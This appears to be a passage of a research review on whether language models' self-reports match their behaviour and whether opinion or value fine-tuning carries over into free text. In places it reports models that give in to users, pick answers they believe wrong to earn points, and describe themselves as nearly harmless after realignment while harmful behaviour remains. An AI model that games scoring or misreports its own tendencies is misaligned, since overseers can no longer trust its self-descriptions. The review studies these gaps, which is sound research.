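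The flattering answer was more accurate in a test of whether models pick an answer they believe is wrong because it earns more points. Self-reports were only 2 points too low in that test, while answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Averaged over all nine tests, however, self-reports were 19 points too low and answers about AI agents were 7 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of the two biases after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

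### Larger models

The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Across the twelve entries, higher exam scores tended to go with better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

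Lindsey found the strongest signs of introspection in the most capable Claude models tested. The two results are compatible because detecting a concept that is currently active is a different ability from estimating how often the model gives in to users.

### Training on a record of the model's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves. They measured how often each model answered "yes" to many kinds of question, then trained it to state those rates. For instance, a model might see several questions and have to say that it would answer "yes" to 83 out of 100 like them. When tested on kinds of question left out of training, all four models had become better at predicting how strongly they favour "yes" whatever the question.

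But the training also changed how the models answered. Self-description and behaviour depend on the same weights, so an update that teaches a model to output "83" can also change how often it says "yes". The record then describes an earlier version of the model. The researchers could measure the behaviour again and retrain, but retraining might change the behaviour again. They call this a fixed-point problem, because training has to produce a description that is still true after the model has learned it.

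Gemma 4 31B's behaviour changed little, so its description remained nearly correct. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed most, so its description partly matched how it used to behave. Guo and colleagues reduced the same kind of drift by penalising changes in behaviour.

The gains were also narrow, and none of the training broadly improved self-reports on the nine tests. In one version, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but its self-report score on the behavioural tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

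### Questionnaires about chatbot behaviour

Researchers can also test untrained self-reports by comparing models with one another. Many studies have done this with human personality tests, but a poor match between self-reports and behavior could then mean only that human traits don't suit chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were consistent and grouped into five traits, including verbosity and guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests).

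Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). People and a panel of AI judges agreed at 0.51, so the ratings were not just noise.

People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, whereas people rated it as slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance. Models that called themselves verbose did not reliably write more words. They may have been describing a habit of adding things nobody asked for.

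Contreras collected self-reports of the same tendencies through direct statements and through scenarios with four options, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated. This is hard to explain if the models' answers come from a stable internal record of what they are like.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap between what 25 models endorse and the advice they give. They turned questionnaire statements into claims about what a model would advise, then wrote about 2,300 dilemmas to test those claims. Models often agreed that people should think before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. But the researchers required a clear recommendation, so a cautious model could not show caution by hedging.

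Contreras suggests that the later stages of training teach models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. If so, training can shape self-description and behaviour separately, and the two will agree only when the same change happens to affect both.

### Self-descriptions after realignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly flawed data, such as wrong trivia answers, can make it harmful in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves reflect these changes.

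They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. To reverse the effect, they trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they asked the models whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on. The models replied with a word or a rating, or by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the two traits.

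On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19 after realignment. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings also had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of actual replies. Either reading could explain this, because each round of training may have changed behaviour and self-description together. The cases where the two came apart are more informative:

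| Average over three model sizes | Harmfulness when misaligned | After realignment | Self-rating when misaligned | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Trained on code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

After training on correct trivia answers, the models described themselves as nearly harmless, but much of the harmful behaviour remained, mostly in the two smaller models. If those two models' self-ratings had been based on their own tendencies, they should have continued to rate themselves as fairly harmful. The training seems instead to have repaired the self-description faster than the behaviour.

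But the two scales aren't equivalent. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so a model that usually behaves well can still score high. A self-rating of 0.14 might fairly describe its usual behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to call themselves misaligned without introspecting.

### Why models report trained traits better

The good results for lotteries and the poor results in *Strangers to Themselves* are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Lottery training produces a large change in one trait, and the researchers then ask about that trait, often by name. The model's answers only have to shift in the right direction. *Strangers to Themselves* tests whether the model can identify the situations in which it does something more often.

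In this invented example, training makes a model give in to users 50 percentage points more often in every subject:

| Exam subject | Gives in, before | Predicts, before | Gives in, after | Predicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Physics | 20% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| History | 30% | 10% | 80% | 60% |

The predictions rise by exactly as much as the behaviour, so a before-and-after comparison would make the self-report look accurate. But the correlation across subjects is zero both times, because adding the same amount to every number doesn't affect a correlation. A model could correctly report that it had become more sycophantic and still fail Blandfort and Pawar's main test.

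Comparing different models adds another difficulty. To rate itself as more verbose than average, a model needs information about how verbose the others are, and it has to use the rating scale as they do. Comparing a model with its own earlier version mostly avoids this, since both versions probably use the scale similarly.

Still, models can report more than a large change in one trait. GPT-4o reported hundreds of random attribute weights moderately well. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about how it will respond, and that training can connect that information to a report. This may help explain GPT-4o's result. But no single pass through the network computes how often the model gives in across all physics questions, because that rate exists only as a pattern in its responses to many prompts.

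The attribute weights are closer to the first case. The prompt contains the character and the two options, so the model may work out how much each attribute matters as it reads. Lottery training may be closer too, because the vector that Wang and colleagues found pushes the model towards risk whatever the model is reading, including a question about itself. On this account, an untrained tendency is hard to report because the question doesn't make the model compute it, so the model relies on what it has learned about AI assistants. Nobody has yet tested this by looking for these rates in a model's activations.

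A large change in behaviour from training doesn't guarantee an accurate self-report. Dhoot and colleagues made Gemma 4 31B far more risk-averse in its choices, but its self-reports barely changed. The introspective reading is that the model failed to detect a large change in its own behaviour. The common-cause reading is that this training changed the model's choices without changing how it talks, but that doesn't explain why lottery training changes both.

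## What happens when the trained answers are opinions or values?

Training a model on answers that express opinions or values reliably changes how it answers similar questions, including ones that weren't in the training data. It is less clear whether this changes what the model writes in its own words. One small study found no change, a larger one found a big change, and most researchers haven't asked models to write prose.

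Some of these experiments also reverse the order of the lottery experiments, in which researchers train the model on choices and later test its self-reports. Here they train it on self-reports, in the form of value-survey answers about how much something matters to it, and then test whether its other judgements follow.

### Matching the public's answers

For the letter training on Pew survey answers, Jo used Llama 3.2 1B and 70% of a set of 1,506 questions. The measure of success was the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move between options and how far. Suppose a model puts all its probability on "a top priority" for the education question. In the survey, 34.0% of people chose the next option, 8.2% the one after that and 3.9% the last, so the distance is

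0.340 × 1 + 0.082 × 2 + 0.039 × 3 = 0.621 steps

Researchers often divide this by the number of steps from the first option to the last. Here that is three, which gives 0.21.

Fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions. But people disagree, so a model that usually puts most of its probability on one letter can get closer to the public's answers just by spreading its probability more evenly, without learning anything about the public's opinions. Jo also rescaled the base model's letter scores by a single number, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order. That alone reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

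The same doubt applies to the results across topics. Jo trained separate copies of the model on single topics, such as religion, gender or COVID, and tested each on the others. Nearly every combination showed an improvement. The largest gains were from politics and COVID to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to everyday uses of technology. These pairs are related, so some knowledge of opinions probably carried over. But a model that had only become less certain about answer letters would also improve on every topic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model trained on the full question set did become less certain, and its accuracy fell on almost all the topics shown.

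A larger study makes it more likely that models learn something about opinions themselves. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 3,229 Pew questions, stating each time which group of Americans was answering, such as people who live in the South. They then tested the models on questions from a different organisation's survey. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the distance between its answers and those of real respondents was 0.160 with the best prompt and 0.096 after training. Spreading probability evenly over the options would give 0.208, so flatter probabilities probably don't explain the whole gain. Two random samples of real respondents differ by 0.033.

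However, this model learned to predict what other people think. A pollster can know that Southerners favour a policy without favouring it, and learning the same thing need not change a model's own replies about the policy.

Even within the survey format, training can affect answers that researchers didn't mean to change. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to answer the World Values Survey as members of 63 demographic groups, defined by country, sex, age and education. They then trained Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the five groups it matched worst. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, and all five improved. But the training also changed the model's answers for groups that weren't in the training data, and the five worst matches were now entirely different groups, elderly Chinese instead of elderly Americans.

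### The test that found no change in free text

The main evidence that opinion training doesn't change a model's prose comes from Jo. Jo reports "no discernible difference" after training, based on reading the 100 free-text replies to each of its eight questions for general trends.

Only two of the eight questions, on the death penalty and universal healthcare, call for a political opinion. The others are a greeting, the model's favourite colour, the scientific method, the capital of France, a short story and a joke. Jo didn't score the replies for the position they took, so a reader could easily have missed a moderate shift, such as a rise from 20 to 30 in 100 replies leaning towards the death penalty, especially if most replies listed arguments on both sides. Even a careful count could not have ruled out chance as the cause of a shift that size.

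The expected change is also unclear. Every lottery item pushes the risky copy in the same direction, but the target here was the whole spread of American opinion. If the training had carried over perfectly to prose, the 100 replies would not have shared a single new opinion, because some would have favoured the death penalty and others opposed it, in roughly the survey's proportions.

The model's size is another problem. Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion weights, while the lottery self-reports came from models with at least 9 billion. Atkinson and colleagues found that small models could learn preferences well but still report them badly, so the lack of change in this model is weak evidence about larger ones.

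Reading the model's replies did reveal a change in a companion experiment. Jo trained the same model on answers of one or a few words from the game show *Family Feud*, in which players guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. Afterwards the model wrote shorter replies, told jokes without punchlines, and broke off about a third of its stories early. Jo thinks this is because the model had learned to produce the marker that ends a reply. Reading could therefore detect large changes in free text, but a slightly different view of healthcare is much harder to see than a missing punchline.

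### Teaching a model to rate one value lower

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, pushed models toward particular values. They wrote 594 statements expressing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity. The model had to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement "motivates your actions" and reply with only the number.

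For each of ten values, the researchers trained a copy of Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to rate that value's statements 1 and to repeat the model's own earlier ratings for the other nine values. They also trained a control copy of each model to repeat its earlier ratings for all ten, so any difference between the two copies should come from the lowered value.

The models' learning generalized to unseen statements, where ratings of the lowered value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

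The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. Someone who cares a lot about security would side with the writer, and someone who cares less might side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake, the verdict that someone more committed to that value would favour, and the verdict that someone less committed would favour. Two people checked 290 of these labels and mostly found them reasonable.

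The models never wrote a reply to these posts. Nie and colleagues computed the probability of three fixed verdicts: the writer is wrong, the writer isn't wrong, or neutral. They then compared each trained copy with the control:

gain = Δp(low) − Δp(high) + 0.5 × Δp(other)

"Low" is the verdict that fits less commitment to the value, "high" is the one that fits more, and "other" is the remaining one. The table shows the gain in per cent for the values with enough posts.

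| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Weighted average | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

The gains look larger than they are because the formula counts a direct switch twice. If 10 percentage points of probability move from the high verdict to the low one, the formula gives 10 + 10 = 20. Qwen's average of 18.5 therefore equals about 9 points moving from one verdict to its opposite. That is still a real effect on a task very different from the training, and Qwen's security result is large.

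This is good evidence that value training can affect judgements outside the survey, but not that it affects the model's free-form writing. The posts are long and varied, but the model still answers with one of a few labels. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open-ended advice and dialogue to future work.

### Why conformity did not carry over

Lowering conformity reduced survey ratings by 1.9 to 3.1 points, as intended, but moved the verdicts slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the conformity statements was responsible. About three quarters of the statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow" or "obey", and only a fifth contained words of action, such as "choose" or "pursue".

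They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements in more active terms and retrained the models. The gains became positive but small, between 2.0 and 3.6. They also did the reverse, making the statements less active for three values that had carried over well, and the gains shrank in every model. For universalism in Qwen, the gain fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

These results count against the idea that training changes how much weight the model gives a value. If it did, the phrasing of the statements should matter less, since the target rating was 1 either way. But the rewriting may also have changed what the statements mean. In one example, the original speaker was motivated by setting their own goals in education, while the speaker in the rewritten version thinks that clear personal goals are important for motivation. The rewrite largely loses the idea of choosing one's own goals, which is the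 core of self-direction.

### Choosing actions in a game

Nie and colleagues also tested the models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games. They prompted each model to complete certain achievements and score as many points as possible, and the model replied with the number of its next action. The table shows the change in game score compared with the control.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
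|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | −9.6 | −3.1 | −7.3 |
| Power | −5.2 | −2.2 | +6.6 |

Models that had learned to rate achievement low scored worse in every case, as one would expect if they now cared less about it. However, when Falcon and Llama learned to rate power low instead, their scores fell more than half as far, although power is less closely connected to scoring points. Part of the loss in these two models may therefore be a side effect of training on altered ratings. Only Qwen shows a clear difference between the effects of lowering the two ratings.

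The games are a demanding check on behaviour because they test a long series of decisions in new settings. They add little on the question of format, since the model still outputs a single number, as it did in training.

### From sports teams to politics

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to answer "What's your favorite sports team?" One learned 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other learned 98 naming teams from coastal states. The training data didn't mention politics or values. This isn't strictly forced-choice training, because the question lists no options, but the answers are only a few words long.

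Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Both copies then rated their support for nine political causes or positions from 0 to 9. The base model had put over 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. The trained copies spread their probability more widely, and their most likely ratings sometimes moved by several points. For example, they often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the base model rated it at 5.

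But the two copies changed in much the same way. Both became more favourable to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. As with the lotteries, comparing the copies suggests that the models didn't pick up a regional outlook from the team names. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions in general, which the base model normally denies having, or may have become less coherent.

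Terry then tested whether the models would defend their unusual ratings. He put a rating into the model's reply, asked why it had chosen that number, and collected 50 explanations. Some defended the rating and others retracted it. When Terry inserted a rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage into the southern copy's reply, one of its explanations was, "My response should have been a 9". In another, it called marriage equality a basic human right without mentioning the contradiction.

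These replies look like a clear case of training changing the number but not the prose, but the way the ratings were selected could also explain them. The selected ratings were those furthest from the base model's answers, and the trained copies gave some of them only occasionally. A model that would usually answer 9 may well reject a 1 in its own reply.

The copies also had trouble explaining ordinary ratings, such as 5 out of 9 for the Republican Party, which the base model could nearly always justify. One explanation the coastal copy gave for supporting abortion was about taco ingredients. So the failed explanations could come from a general loss of coherence rather than from a political opinion that exists only in the ratings.

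### Survey answers compared with stories

If survey training mostly teaches a model to fill in surveys, stories about a culture should prepare it better for other tasks. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Surveys to Narratives* by training a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures. The training data were World Values Survey answers, Wikipedia articles, or NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms. The adapted models then judged whether texts were offensive by the relevant culture's standards.

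Training on the survey alone improved the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B but not the chat version. Both versions produced fewer invalid answers afterwards, so Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute the improvement to better instruction following rather than a better understanding of the culture.

The next table compares sources of training data for three chat models. The main figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive texts the model finds with how often it is right when it calls a text offensive. The figures in brackets measure distinctiveness.

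| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 29.6 (0.76) | 39.2 (0.81) | 48.1 (0.92) |
| Everyday situations | 38.4 (0.85) | 37.1 (0.79) | 48.3 (0.91) |
| Both | 40.9 (0.89) | 40.0 (0.83) | 47.7 (0.94) |
| Both, plus Wikipedia | 38.2 (0.76) | 37.9 (0.73) | 44.1 (0.86) |

Stories helped Llama a great deal but made little difference to the other two models. If survey training were useless outside surveys, stories should have had an advantage in all three.

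Adilazuarda and colleagues also conclude that survey training makes cultures too alike, based on the distinctiveness score. For each culture, they divide the F1 of its own adapter by the highest F1 any adapter gets on that culture's texts, then average the ratios. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, Korea's value is 0.75.

But this score doesn't measure how different the adapters are. Ten identical adapters would tie on every test, and the average would be a perfect 1. A low score shows only that a culture's own adapter is often not the best one for its texts. The data also don't support the paper's claim that stories consistently improve distinctiveness. In every model, the score with all three sources was no higher than with the survey alone.

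### Choice training that improved free text

In two studies from 2026, training models on choices also changed their free-text answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, used dilemmas in which opposite preferences, such as risk-taking and risk aversion, lead to different answers. The prompt names the preference the model should follow, and the training answers were choices from a list of options. They trained some models on one side of each pair and others on both sides, a method they call Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning.

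The researchers then removed the options and asked for open-ended answers. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fit the preference named in the prompt. Here, A and B stand for the two sides of each pair.

| Model and side named in the prompt | Base | Trained on A | Trained on B | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, side A | 6.54 | 7.15 | 6.15 | 7.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, side B | 8.40 | 7.81 | 8.42 | 8.57 |
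| Qwen2.5 7B, side A | 6.08 | 6.79 | 5.67 | 7.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, side B | 8.59 | 8.03 | 8.43 | 8.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, side A | 6.04 | 6.61 | 6.06 | 7.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, side B | 8.27 | 8.43 | 8.02 | 8.61 |

Training on both sides improved every score, so training a model to pick options can affect what it writes. Training on A alone improved free text for A in all three models, but training on B alone barely changed free text for B in one model and made it slightly worse in the other two. The base models already scored above 8 on B, which left less room to improve.

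The bigger limitation is that the prompt names the preference in both training and testing, so the models may have become better at following a stated preference without acquiring one. A lottery model gets no such instruction, and the question is what it does by default.

### Choice training that changed the model's default view

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did measure the default. Their experiment is probably the closest one on values to the lottery design. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. Each action fits one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism or comfort with uncertainty versus a need for structure. The researchers trained one copy of each model towards each end of six dimensions, making twelve copies per model.

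As in the lottery experiments, all of a copy's training items favour the same side, the topics vary, and another copy is trained to favour the opposite side. The prompt names no preference and asks the model to answer from its usual perspective. On unseen questions, the trained copies of Llama 3.1 chose the side they were trained to favour essentially every time, even on work and family, topics absent from their training.

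The researchers then removed the two options and asked the model to explain its view in a few sentences. Another language model rated the position from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning the strongest agreement with the trained side.

| Training examples seen | Average rating of free text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 48 | 5.54 |
| 251 | 5.90 |
| 1,314 | 6.11 |
| End of training | 6.09 |

The starting value is exactly 4 because the average includes both directions. If the base model scores 5 towards individualism, it scores 3 towards collectivism, and the two average to 4. The rise to 6.09 therefore can't come from a leaning the base model already had. The rise is about 70% of the distance from neutral to the end of the scale, and about three quarters of it appeared within the first 48 examples.

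Dierking and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Llama by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the two options. The free-text score ended at 4.42 with the weakest pressure towards the reward and at 6.16 with the strongest.

Two features of the design make a change in the model's prose answers more likely. The target answers were whole sentences describing an action rather than letters, so training rewarded some of the wording a model would need for an open answer. The request for prose also kept most of the training prompt, including its description of the task as a questionnaire about cultural values. A user who asks for travel advice in an ordinary chat might see a smaller change. The free-text figures come from one model family, with one training run for each copy and one reply per question.

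Even so, the model couldn't have just repeated a memorised option, because the questions were new and came without options. It had to propose an action that fitted the trained side and then argue for it, which is far more than Jo's model did.

### Where choices and prose came apart

In the same models, however, the training affected multiple-choice answers more than written ones. Dierking and colleagues also instructed the trained copies to answer from the opposite side. After training on 1,314 examples, the copies still picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question. When they answered in their own words, they leaned towards the side they had been told to take, averaging 4.89 on a scale where 7 means full compliance, compared with 6.28 for the base model. A copy trained towards individualism might thus not pick the collectivist option when told to, but still write a few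 sentences in favour of it.

More choice training undid most of this damage. The researchers trained the finished models to identify which of two options matched a stated principle, and this changed their free text a second time, in a different way. Compliance in prose rose to 6.63, above the base model, while prose without instructions stayed at 5.44, still well on the trained side. These averages exclude malformed replies, about 13% of the total.

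The evidence on political opinions is limited to multiple-choice answers. Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with 719 Pew questions on which majorities of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans give opposite answers, training on 345 of them and testing on the rest. The trained copies took their group's side on 93% of unseen questions, as measured only by the probabilities of the answer letters.

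### How strong is the case?

The case that opinion training stays in its format is weak. The table sets out the studies that bear on it most directly.

| Study | Trained answer | Consistent direction? | Did free text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | Letter | No, the spread of public opinion | Not visibly |
| Nie and colleagues | Number | Yes | Not tested |
| Terry | Team name | Yes, but not a political one | Explanations often failed to support the rating |
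| Wang, Lin and colleagues | One of the listed options | Set by the prompt | Yes, when the prompt named the preference |
| Dierking and colleagues | Sentence describing an action | Yes | Yes, strongly |

The only direct finding of no change in free text comes from two relevant questions put to a very small model that had not learned to take a side. The best measurement of free text, on hundreds of unseen questions, found a large change. A narrower and more plausible claim is that training only on answer letters, to match a population's mix of answers, has no obvious effect on free text. None of these studies trained a model on one-sided political answers and then scored its free text, so it is unknown whether political opinions differ from other trained answers in this respect.

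The evidence better supports the weaker idea that training affects the trained format most. Ratings in the value survey fell by about half the scale, while verdicts on the Reddit posts moved much less. Models could still argue for options they would no longer choose.

The contrast with the lottery experiments is therefore smaller than it first appears. None of these researchers asked the trained models to describe their politics or values in their own words, and such a description would be the closest equivalent of a model calling itself risk-seeking. The remaining differences could come from the form of the training answers, whether those answers all favour one side, or the questions researchers asked afterwards.

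## How much does the answer format alone change what a model says?

Format alone can change a model's answers a great deal. Chat models may agree with a political statement when they have to pick an option but argue against it in a blog post, even though nobody has trained them on opinions. Training on multiple-choice questions can also improve a model's choices without changing its written answers. But the format of the training answers can't fully explain why models report some trained dispositions and not others, because lottery training also uses single-letter answers.

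### Agreeing in one format and disagreeing in another

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten chat models on the Political Compass Test. This questionnaire has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on a choice, four of the ten models never picked one, and the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't count as a choice. The model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion in 95 of them and argued both sides in 63.

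Most earlier studies dealt with models declining to choose by ordering them to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful orders, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. The GPT-3.5 models mostly complied, while the GPT-4 models rarely did. A forced answer may therefore show which option a model leans towards under pressure, but it hides the fact that the model usually declines.

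They then removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each statement, for example in a blog post. They used ten wordings in each format and took the majority answer. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but disagreed with them in prose, and Mistral did the same with 23. The prose prompts also required a clear stance, so the models weren't simply giving neutral answers once the options were gone.

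No statement moved the other way, from disagreement to agreement. The models seem to have been more willing to agree with a statement when picking an option than when writing about it. If the formats had instead brought out different political views, we would expect some changes in each direction. Most of the changes on economic statements did move the models to the right, but the greater willingness to agree when picking an option could also explain this if the statements they stopped agreeing with were mostly left-wing.

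Small changes in wording also mattered. In multiple choice, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements when only the wording of the opening question changed, for instance from "thoughts" to "view". Newer models may be more consistent. Still, a mismatch between a trained model's multiple-choice and written answers doesn't show that training failed to change the written ones, since the two may have disagreed before training. Jo's comparison with replies from before training avoids this problem.

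### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

A model's choices can be very consistent and still have no visible effect on its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven recent models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species. For each model and kind of outcome, the researchers fitted a utility score u to every outcome, so that the model's probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j rises with uᵢ − uⱼ.

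Each of the 28 sets of scores correctly predicted at least 88.9% of the choices held out of the fitting, and the average was 94.4%.

The models were then offered the outcomes as prizes. They wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the prizes.

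Across 8,400 pairs, the models didn't write better for the outcomes they preferred, as they should have if the preferences worked as incentives. The table compares this test with two others that used the same kinds of task.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the expected side won | Model and task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
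| With or without an appeal to do well | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The second and third rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. The models also reacted to some prizes. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work beat a version written without a sponsor only 40.5% of the time. But this isn't a close match for the preference test, because the researchers chose causes that developers probably train models to avoid, and the comparison prompt had no prize.

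The experiment tests whether a preference makes a model try harder, not whether the model would express that preference in its own words. Someone who would rather fund one charity than another might write equally good essays for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did show up in their advice about donations. They also didn't train the preferences they measured. Their result is best read as a warning that held-out accuracy, such as the Gemma 3 lottery model's 97%, is by itself little evidence of what else changed.

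### Training on choices and testing written answers

Several teams have trained models in one answer format and tested them in another, using questions with correct answers. These experiments test knowledge and reasoning, so they can show whether an improvement in one format carries over to another, but not whether a model would describe a disposition.

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. Both copies reasoned before answering, but one finished with a letter and the other with the full text of its answer. On free-form questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the full-text copy scored 51% and the letter copy 41%. The letter copy scored slightly higher on multiple-choice questions.

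Training on letters probably left the written answers about as good as before, since the original model scored 41.5% on what appears to be the same test. The paper suggests that training on full text encourages deeper reasoning, while training on letters risks shallow pattern matching. A simpler explanation is that the full-text copy had practiced giving answers in the form the test required. The "free-form" test may also not be fully open-ended, since the paper's full-text training prompts still listed the possible answers, only without letters.

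Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, controlled the comparison better. They wrote each of 11,842 exam questions in four formats, with three wordings per format, and counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two wordings right. They then fine-tuned the 9-billion-weight model GLM4-9B on different mixtures of formats. The two 30% mixtures and the multiple-choice set contained the same number of training examples.

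| Training | Solved in all four formats | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 12.1% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, picked at random | 17.0% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| 30% in all formats, picked for inconsistent answers | 17.8% | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
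| Every question in all formats | 19.6% | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5.5 points but didn't change accuracy on open-ended questions. The mixed-format training sets used no more examples, so their advantage must come from the variety of formats. The last row is less comparable because its training set was about twice as large.

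The mixtures also gave the model practice in the test's formats, so some of the gain may come from getting better at filling in blanks and judging statements rather than from better access to what it had learned. With the mixtures, scores improved most on true-or-false questions, which a model can often get right by guessing.

Model size also made a difference. Of the questions that the untrained 9-billion-weight model solved in at least one format, it solved 15.8% in all four. For an untrained 32-billion-weight version the figure was 28.9%, higher than the smaller model reached even after full training (21.3%). Part of this difference is because the larger model knows more answers, but it is still another reason not to generalise from Jo's very small model.

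The results in medicine conflict. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) compared models all based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on medical questions in different formats, some with worked examples and others with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained all of them except AlphaMed, which comes from another team. A language model judged the short answers.

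| Training format and method | Multiple choice | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% |
| Choices, worked examples | 39.6% | 48.0% |
| Choices, reinforcement learning | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| Choices, reinforcement learning (AlphaMed) | 40.5% | 9.5% |
| Short answers, worked examples | 37.7% | 46.6% |
| Short answers, reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 25.2% |
| Ranked lists, worked examples | 10.7% | 1.2% |

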